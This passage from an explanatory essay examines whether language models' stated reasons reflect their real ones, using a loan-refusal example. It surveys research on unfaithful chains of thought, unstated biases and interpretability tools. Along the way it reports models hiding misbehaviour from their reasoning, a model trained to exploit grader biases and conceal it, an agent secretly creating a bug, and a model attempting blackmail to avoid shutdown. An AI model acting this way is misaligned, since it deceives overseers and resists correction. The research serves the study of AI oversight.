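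Someone can also ask about a particular factor instead of leaving the selection of factors to the model. For the lender, this would mean asking directly about the postcode. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to state whether and how their answer would change without a given part of the input. It reports that the explanations tracked changes in the models' behaviour, even though the training examples described the original model's behaviour.

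*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scores such explanations by whether the edit changes the prediction, how much of the original text it preserves, and how far it falls on words that people had marked as evidence. On the last measure, a model that truthfully altered the postcode might score badly if the people marking the application thought that only income and debts were relevant.

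Models also explain a choice by pointing to something the alternative lacked. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested small open models on trivia questions with several candidate answers, such as films. If the stated reason for rejecting a film was that its profile did not give the date of the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence giving a date and asked again. In about 32 per cent of the explanations that named a specific gap, the profile already contained the supposedly missing information, so those explanations were false.

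For the rest, the results were mixed. In one set of three models, adding the supposedly missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Rastogi did not find this effect in a second set of models, or when the first set chose from six candidates instead of four. With six candidates, even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when he added it to the film the model had criticised than when he added it to one the model had not mentioned.

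A lender could use the same method. If its model rejected an application because the file contained no proof of income, staff could add the proof and run the application again. They should also run a second copy with an unrelated document added instead, to check whether any addition would have changed the result.

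## Whether language models' stated reasons are their actual ones

When a model's stated reason is a missing document, staff can test it by adding the document and running the application again. Most of the reasons that language models write reach people without such a test. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application, decides, and drafts the letter. The applicant's refusal letter cites her debt ratio of 40. The model could have justified an approval just as plausibly by writing that her steady income outweighed her debts, so she can't tell from the quality of the letter whether her debts contributed to the refusal.

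### Explanations requested after the answer

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from all the text so far. If a loan officer sees a refusal and asks why, the model runs again and writes an explanation. The explanation came after the refusal, so it cannot have caused it, but it might still describe the actual cause correctly.

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a language model cannot report how it produced an earlier answer. When asked to explain the answer, the model has its text but no record of the calculations behind it, so the explanation is just one more output. The paper discusses the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT itself, which replied that the case was real and was in the legal databases.

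But the same network makes the decision and writes the explanation, so whatever made it count debts heavily when it decided could also affect what it writes about them afterwards. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report such influences. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers had given each attribute a random weight. The models saw 50 of each person's choices but never the weights.

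In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute and compared the answers with the weights that best fitted the models' choices. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match. For the original models, which had not seen the choices, it was only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats does not explain the result. When Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the imaginary people, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75. Reports also improved for choices the researchers had not taught, with GPT-4o's correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people is about 0.80.

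So Sarkar's title is too strong. But a correlation of 0.75 means that the reported weights account for only a little over half of the variation in the real ones, and the one badly misreported weight could be the postcode's. The researchers also listed the attributes that they asked the models about, whereas a loan officer who asked only about income and debt would learn nothing about the postcode. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, since training a model to make certain choices may also have taught it to describe itself as making them.

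### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* can help cause the answer, because the model predicts each next word from all the text so far, including what it has written itself. Suppose the model adds up the applicant's debt payments, writes "16,000 a year", and divides by her income of 40,000. The written figure then helps produce the 40 percent ratio, and perhaps the refusal.

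Reasoning that comes before an answer may still not influence it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and makes the model answer at once. If the answer stops changing early on, it was probably already fixed by then, and the later sentences only rationalise it. The lender could test the refusal this way. If the model already refused the applicant after its first sentence, before it had mentioned her debts, the paragraph about debts did not produce the decision. That paragraph might still give the right reasons, as a clerk might when writing up her own decision a week late.

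Other evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning often does not explain why it gave one answer rather than the other. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning that models wrote when they reached opposite conclusions on the same question. These pieces of reasoning were 96 per cent as similar to each other as pieces that reached the same conclusion. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed by a statistically significant amount.

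A chain of thought can also be necessary for an answer and still leave out part of what produced it. The model may need to write down the debt payments to calculate the ratio, but it can use the postcode on the form without writing it down. Some researchers overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

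### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by adding something to a question that should not affect the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or invented metadata that lists A as correct. If the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions the addition.

In "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues put cues in prompts to bias models toward particular answers. The models often gave those answers and justified them without mentioning the cues. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues found the same fault in newer models trained to reason at length before answering.

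Some newer language models write a long passage of "thinking" and then a shorter answer for the user, and it matters which of the two people read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced such a model.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the thinking only | 55.4% |
| In both the thinking and the answer | 32.4% |
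| In neither | 11.8% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |

The thinking mentioned the hint in about 88 per cent of cases, compared with about 33 per cent for the answer. A lender that copied the answer into its letter could therefore leave out a factor that its staff might have found in the thinking.

These figures come from a keyword search, and a model's reasoning can mention a factor without acknowledging that it affected the answer. If the reasoning included "the postcode is flagged, but this is irrelevant" and the postcode then caused the refusal, the applicant would be worse informed than if the reasoning had omitted the postcode. *Lie to Me* (2026) therefore uses a stricter rule. Reasoning passes only if it relies on the hint to reach the answer, so it fails if it mentions the hint but dismisses it.

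*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, because nobody should expect a step-by-step explanation to cover a network's whole computation. An account can indeed be incomplete without being false. But the hint in these tests changed the answer, and a reader who finds a full argument for that answer will naturally assume that the argument produced it.

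Planted hints are artificial, and a model that ignores them could still have other influences that its stated reasons leave out. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite correct answers, in the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and asked the models each question ten times.

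Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, and its stated reason was that India is in the northern hemisphere. When the researchers asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, but its stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126 of 200. Its reasoning never mentioned the order of the names, the only thing that had changed.

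Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of reversed questions as unfaithful only if a model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two and its errors fitted a general leaning towards yes or no. The rate was 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The rate rose slightly when that model was allowed a much longer chain of thought, because it then invented reasons for answers it had previously declined to give. The researchers admit that reversing a question may simply lead a model to recall different facts. The low rates also concern one kind of influence on questions with a right answer, so they do not show how the same models would treat job applicants.

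### Race, sex and religion

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen résumés that were identical except for names and other signs of race or sex. They instructed the models not to discriminate. This worked in simple versions of the task, but when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

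They then looked at the written reasoning in the conditions where models had shown a statistically significant bias. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or sex. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex for 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Removing names would not be enough to prevent the bias, because models also favoured otherwise anonymous candidates who listed a historically Black college.

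Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, extended the test to loans and university admissions, and to factors that nobody had listed in advance. A language model read a sample of applications and suggested what might affect a decision. The researchers had each factor added to some copies of an application and removed from others, then compared the decisions. They reported a factor if it moved decisions significantly in one direction and was cited in the reasoning in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

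One of their cases closely resembles the lender's letter. Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other. Its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as a weakness outweighed by good credit in the approval. It did not give religion as a reason either time. Over 2,500 invented applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed.

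Five of the seven models also approved women slightly more often than men, with no mention of sex in their stated reasons, and three favoured applicants who seemed more fluent in English. Some unmentioned factors may be legitimate, and Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair. An effect of a few points also means that religion or sex did not change the outcome for most applicants. But an applicant whose letter discusses only her debts cannot tell whether either one changed hers.

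The method seems to work fairly well. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour some applicants and hide it, they detected 85 per cent of the planted biases. However, the method can test only the factors that the first model suggests, and altering an application may change more than intended. The researchers also count a factor as cited even when the reasoning dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' backgrounds and called them irrelevant to lending, so the results leave out some of its possible biases. Under the rule in *Lie to Me*, such a dismissal would count against the model if the background had affected the decision.

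### When a task needs written reasoning

The best case for reading chains of thought comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had repeatedly failed to solve, together with a clue to the answer. A model that then got the answer right must have used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to work out.

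Models often didn't mention simple clues, as in the earlier experiments. But in 21,272 runs with clues too complex for a model to use without writing anything down, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly hid what the model had done. A second model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3 per cent of the cases where a model had used the clue, and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the rest.

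METR's standard is looser than a loan applicant's would be. Reasoning passes if it shows every major step, even if it misstates where the steps came from. In METR's example, a model works through the clue's arithmetic but says the numbers came to it in a dream. This is enough to catch a model using a clue. But a loan officer who read that a deduction came from "general risk factors" would know that something had lowered the score, not that it was the postcode. When METR required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, the models did not reliably do so, even with complex clues. METR thought mentions of the clues might have been unusually common because the prompts pushed the models to use them.

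The result still helps predict which parts of a rationale to trust. If the lender's model has to go through 12 months of bank statements to find a car loan that is about to end, it will probably need to write the steps down, and staff can follow them. But it can react to a name or a postcode without writing any steps down. Karvonen and Marks draw the same contrast between demanding problems and résumé screening, where a model can easily write a plausible rationale whatever influenced it. In lending and hiring, the influences that people most need to hear about are mostly ones that require no written steps.

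### GPT-6 Astra

Newer models' reasoning is not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, reports that the model's "monitorability" is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The company's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that the chain of thought reveals less of the model's misbehaviour.

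OpenAI says that its concern rests largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. Although these findings don't concern loans, they mean that a lender who tests one model and finds its reasoning informative cannot assume the same of the next.

Future designs could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which a network passes its data through the same layers several times. The experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read models' reasoning at all. METR's good results depend on models having to write out their reasoning to do a task. If a model can reason more before it writes anything, fewer tasks will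 require this.

Training may also make models more likely to state their actual reasons. *CRoS* (2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for its effect on the answer. It gives a few examples, chosen by the researchers, in which the trained model names the hint that other models leave out. In one, the model works out the correct answer, notes that the metadata suggests another, and still gives the wrong answer from the metadata. A lender's model trained this way might report that it used an applicant's postcode and go on using postcodes, but the applicant would at least know what to challenge.

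### What the lender may tell the applicant

The lender can always say that its system wrote a certain text, but this is of little use to the applicant. If someone has checked her ratio and the policy, the lender can also say that the policy permits a refusal at her level of debt. That is a justification, even if a language model drafted it. Sarkar suggests that before a model offers arguments for and against its answer, it should state that it cannot explain its behaviour. A lender could put a similar warning in its letters, but the applicant still would not know why she was refused.

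What the lender may not do is turn the model's rationale into "we refused you because your debts are too high" without further evidence. It has to run the application again:

| Statement | What the lender must check first |
|---|---|
| "A debt ratio of 30 would have got you the loan." | The model approves her application when only the ratio changes to 30 |
| "Your postcode did not affect the result." | The model still refuses her when only the postcode changes |
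| "We refused you because of your debts." | Lower debts reverse the refusal, and changing other factors that might matter does not |

A language model may give different answers to the same application, so one run of each version is not enough. Suppose the lender submits the applicant's file 20 times unchanged, and the model refuses her 19 times. In 20 runs with her debt ratio changed to 38, it also refuses her 19 times, but in 20 runs with an unflagged postcode, it refuses her only twice. The lender would then have to name the postcode in its letter, even if all 20 chains of thought for the unchanged file mentioned only debt.

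The lender needs to test many applications before making a general claim, such as that its model does not use postcodes. If the model always gave the same answer to the same application, and changing the postcode altered none of 300 randomly chosen decisions, the lender could be about 95 per cent confident that postcode decides fewer than one case in a hundred. If the model's answers vary, the lender should compare how often decisions change when the postcode is changed with how often they change when the application stays the same. It should also count changes in individual decisions as well as in approval rates. If a flagged postcode turned 50 approvals into refusals and 50 refusals into approvals, the approval rate would stay the same even though 50 people had lost a loan because of their address.

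The lender would have to repeat these tests whenever it changed the model or its instructions, since Karvonen and Marks found that a few sentences about a company were enough to bring back a bias. However many tests it ran, it could not truthfully write "these were all our reasons", because it would have tested only the factors that a person or another model had suggested. It could list those factors and say what happened when it changed each one.

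## Whether a network's mechanism can count as its reasons

Rerunning an application with a different postcode shows whether the postcode mattered, but not how the model used it. Some researchers instead examine the inside of the neural network to produce a *mechanistic account*, a description of the internal representations and steps by which the network computes an output. With a good mechanistic account, the lender could describe how the model got from the applicant's file to a refusal, but that description might still not give her the model's reasons.

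### From neurons to a diagram

Anyone who has a copy of a language model can print out the numbers inside it. But a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where they worked. They proceeded in three stages:

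1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at once. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, such as texts about Texas.
2. For a particular prompt, they calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered later ones. They removed the weak links, grouped similar features by hand and drew the result as a diagram.
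3. They suppressed or boosted features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the diagram predicted.

The second network is a surrogate, so Rudin's objection applies to any diagram based on it. The third stage partly addresses this objection because it tests the original model. In one case, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the diagram, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The diagram also showed a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using both routes at once.

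### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. It had used two routes in parallel. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimated the sum as near 92. The other worked out the exact last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school.

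Researchers think the model's explanation of how it adds does not match how it actually adds because it learned each differently. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add by developing whatever internal steps gave correct answers.

Carrying the 1 proves that 95 is correct, so the model's explanation was a sound justification, but the model did not reach the answer that way. Its actual method is also sound as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, because only one number with the right last digit is then close enough. Changing the numbers in the question would not have revealed that the model used a different method, because both methods give the same sum when carried out correctly. The difference matters to anyone predicting the model's mistakes, since an estimate that was too high could lead to 105, which nobody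 would get by forgetting to carry.

Other models add in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by a process a little like turning the hands of a clock. Developers can also build in a method they have already checked. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a network to add six-digit numbers, worked out its algorithm and copied it into a larger network. After further training, mostly on subtraction, the larger network used the copied part for both addition and subtraction.

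A second false explanation was fitted to an answer the user had supplied. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. They added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (in radians it is about 0.76). The diagram showed that it had worked backwards to this figure by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's written working led to those instead. On an easier problem that involved the square root of 0.64, it calculated the root correctly whatever answer they suggested.

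### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

The addition example suggests that a model's mechanism and what it can say about itself may be far apart. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model can report. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how much a state disposes the model to produce each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text. It uses the matrix

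J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer for one position in the text, and h_final is the list at the last layer for the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h would affect h_final. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 texts so that J would reflect what a state generally disposes the model to say, not just its use in one sentence. To read a particular state, they multiply it by J and convert the result into a score for each word.

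When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then replaced the part of the state that represented "spider" with one that represented "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

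The researchers also tested whether the sayable part of a concept affected the answer more than the rest did. They measured the unspoken concept without using the lens, then split the result into the sayable part, which the lens could read, and the remainder. The sayable part made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they stopped the change from spreading to the sayable part.

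These results bring a model's mechanism closer to reasons it could state, because some of the states that lead to an answer are ones the model could put into words if asked. Another experiment bears on Peters's point that stating reasons commits people but not black boxes. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles, then tested it without interrupting. In one test, the model had to report on progress after an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. Training reduced the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppressing the ethical concepts that training had added raised it to 0.22. What a model is disposed to say can therefore affect what it does, although here the developers created the connection by training, and the model did not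 hold itself to anything it had said before.

However, much of what a model does bypasses these states. In another experiment, the researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both cases but affected only the answers to questions. In a similar experiment on line length, the model broke its lines in the right place without any number appearing in the lens.

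A postcode could also affect a loan decision either through a concept such as "risky area", which the model could report, or automatically, the way Spanish grammar shapes the next word. A loan officer could not tell whether the postcode had mattered by checking whether "postcode" appeared in the lens.

### What a mechanism would need to be a reason

If the lender told the applicant that feature 8,214,006 had reached a value of 3.1, it would give her part of a causal explanation but no justification. Wilfrid Sellars argued in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956) that when we say someone knows something, we are placing her state in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than just describing what is going on inside her. Davidson took a similar view of perception in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), arguing that a sensation may cause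 a belief but only another belief can be a reason for holding it.

Neither argument shows that a physical state cannot also be a reason. Davidson himself held that every mental event is a physical event. The same event can have one description that justifies nothing and another that gives someone's reason. For a state of a network to have a description of the second kind, it seems reasonable to require at least that

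1. the state has content, for example that the applicant's debts are high,
2. it causes the output through that content,
3. the content bears on whether the output is right, and
4. the state works in the same way in other cases.

| State | Has content | Causes the output through it | Bears on whether the output is right | Works the same way elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas", for the answer Austin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
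| "Ends in 5", for the answer 95 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user's 4, for the cosine 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Only as the user's word | Yes, for other suggested answers |
| The flagged postcode, in the loan formula | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

One sign that a state has content is that it can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found features that respond to familiar names and suppress the model's default tendency to say it cannot answer. In one case the model recognized a researcher's name but did not know any of the researcher's papers, and it made up an answer. The familiar name had led it to mistakenly treat the question as one it could answer. The postcode entry in the loan formula can also be wrong, for instance if the lender has flagged an area by accident.

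The second condition requires more than causing the output. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would break whatever they meant. If suppressing a state inside a network changes the answer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the state's content mattered, since the damage alone might have changed it. Swapping one content for another gives better evidence, because if "ant" had only disrupted the calculation, there would be no reason to expect 6.

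Taken strictly, the third condition would rule out Ines's grudge, which was her operative reason even though it had no bearing on whether refusing was right. An operative reason requires only that the decider treats the content as relevant, rightly or wrongly. A state that also meets the third condition may be a *good* reason. The user's 4 is a mixed case. Someone's hand calculation is some evidence for the final answer, so the model could fairly have written that it was relying on the user. Instead, it presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation that independently supported the user's answer.

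The addition feature does remarkably well on the fourth condition. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in tables of costs, in astronomical measurements and in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to supply the year. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps had less consistent effects. Exchanging France for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, but only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. Stronger swaps succeeded 101 times.

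Reasons also do not have to work the same way in every case. Dancy argued in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a fact may count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. A debt ratio of 40 should matter less if a car loan is about to end. But if it mattered less only because the applicant lived outside the flagged area, the lender would need to defend that difference.

The formula in the bottom row of the table has three inputs and passes almost every test, yet hardly anyone would say that it has reasons. The four conditions may be necessary, but they aren't enough, because they don't show that anything in the formula treats the postcode as counting against a loan. Graff doubts that the states of a black-box model can show this either.

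We explain what people do by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a borrower's debts are high or wanting to avoid a loss. In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), David Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems in the same way. One of his goals is "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes, wants or considers probable. A feature for debt shows that the model is using the concept, but not what it takes to be true about anyone's debts. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their lens, which can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" but not how the model relates them. In a loan decision, the lens might show "postcode" and "risk" because the model treats postcode as evidence of risk, or because its instructions forbid that.

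Researchers could get closer to an answer by telling the lender's model that the list of flagged areas was out of date and then checking whether the postcode stopped affecting its decisions. If it did, and other grounds also stopped affecting decisions once the researchers discredited them, it would be more natural to say that the model had been treating the postcode as a reason.

### Mathematics or causes

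Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, raises a different difficulty by denying that explanations of models are causal. On his view, a trained network is a mathematical function, and software in general is an abstract specification that many computers can run. The loan formula gives 520 for the applicant's details just as 2 + 2 gives 4, and nothing in arithmetic causes anything else. If he is right, Davidson's account of operative reasons, which requires a cause, cannot apply to a model as such.

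Buijsman still keeps most of what people want from a causal explanation. The output depends on the input, and the easiest way to find out how is to run the model on a different input. But he has to explain why the dependence goes only one way. If we know that the applicant gets a loan with a score of exactly 550, and that only her debt ratio has changed, we can work out that the ratio is 30, but the approval does not explain the ratio. He answers that any computer running the program has to process the input before it can reach the output.

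He also accepts that physical causes are at work in each run, and the run is what matters for accountability. The lender refused the applicant after a particular computer processed her file. If a memory fault had turned an approval into a refusal, the mathematical function would still map her file to an approval, so it could not explain why she was refused. Buijsman sets aside bugs and malfunctions for this reason. When everything works properly, causal and mathematical explanations will cite the same factors, so the lender can write the same letter using either one. Researchers who swap one feature for another are changing numbers in a real computer, so Davidson's "because" can apply to what they find.

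### Exposing a false rationale

A more practical doubt is whether researchers can tell which mechanism a network used. In "Everything, Everywhere, All at Once" (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively and found that several different circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could fit more than one interpretation. Two teams could therefore draw different diagrams of how the network refused the applicant, and both might pass the usual tests. This would matter a great deal to someone who wanted the one true account of how the model decided, but less to the applicant if the postcode had a decisive role in every diagram that passed.

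The diagrams are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then captures only a small fraction of what the model does. It does not trace why a model attends to one part of a prompt and not another, so it could not show why the model used the user's suggested answer. In the addition example, the model might have done some carrying in a part of the network that the diagram left out. In the cosine example, the researchers identified an influence that the written working concealed, and changing that influence changed the working. This evidence is stronger because it does not depend on failing to find something.

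This kind of evidence can show that a stated rationale is false even if the mechanism is not itself a reason. If a security camera showed Ines sending Paul her refusal before she opened the rota, the recording would refute her claim that she based the refusal on the rota, even though the order of events is not a reason for refusing a day off. Similarly, the applicant doesn't need to know whether the lender's model has beliefs to show that its refusal letter is incomplete. If suppressing the model's response to her postcode turns the refusal into an approval while her debts stay the same, a letter that cites only her debts omits a decisive factor.

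Examining a network's internals can also reveal influences that nobody would have thought to test. Both groups of researchers studied a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit supposed biases in the automatic graders used in training, and not to disclose this. One supposed bias was in favour of poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Someone who asked the model why it had added such a verse would probably not have got the real answer. Lindsey and colleagues found features for these biases that were active in all 100 conversations they tried. When they suppressed such features, the chance that the model would start adding a verse of this kind fell from about 48 to 12 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues' lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" in this model even on unrelated prompts, but never in a comparison model.

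Sometimes a hidden influence contributes to good behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in an invented situation where it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed its representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused on ethical grounds in most of the others, so its principles explained much of its restraint. But some of the original restraint depended on recognising a test, and a forum that saw only the 180 refusals would have overestimated how reliably the model would refuse in a real office.

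Failing to find a problem is much weaker evidence than finding one. Lindsey and colleagues warn that people should be only very modestly reassured if their methods find no problem in a model, because the methods could easily have missed it. A regulator could therefore use a traced and tested effect of the postcode as evidence against the lender, but should give little weight to a diagram from the lender that doesn't show the postcode.
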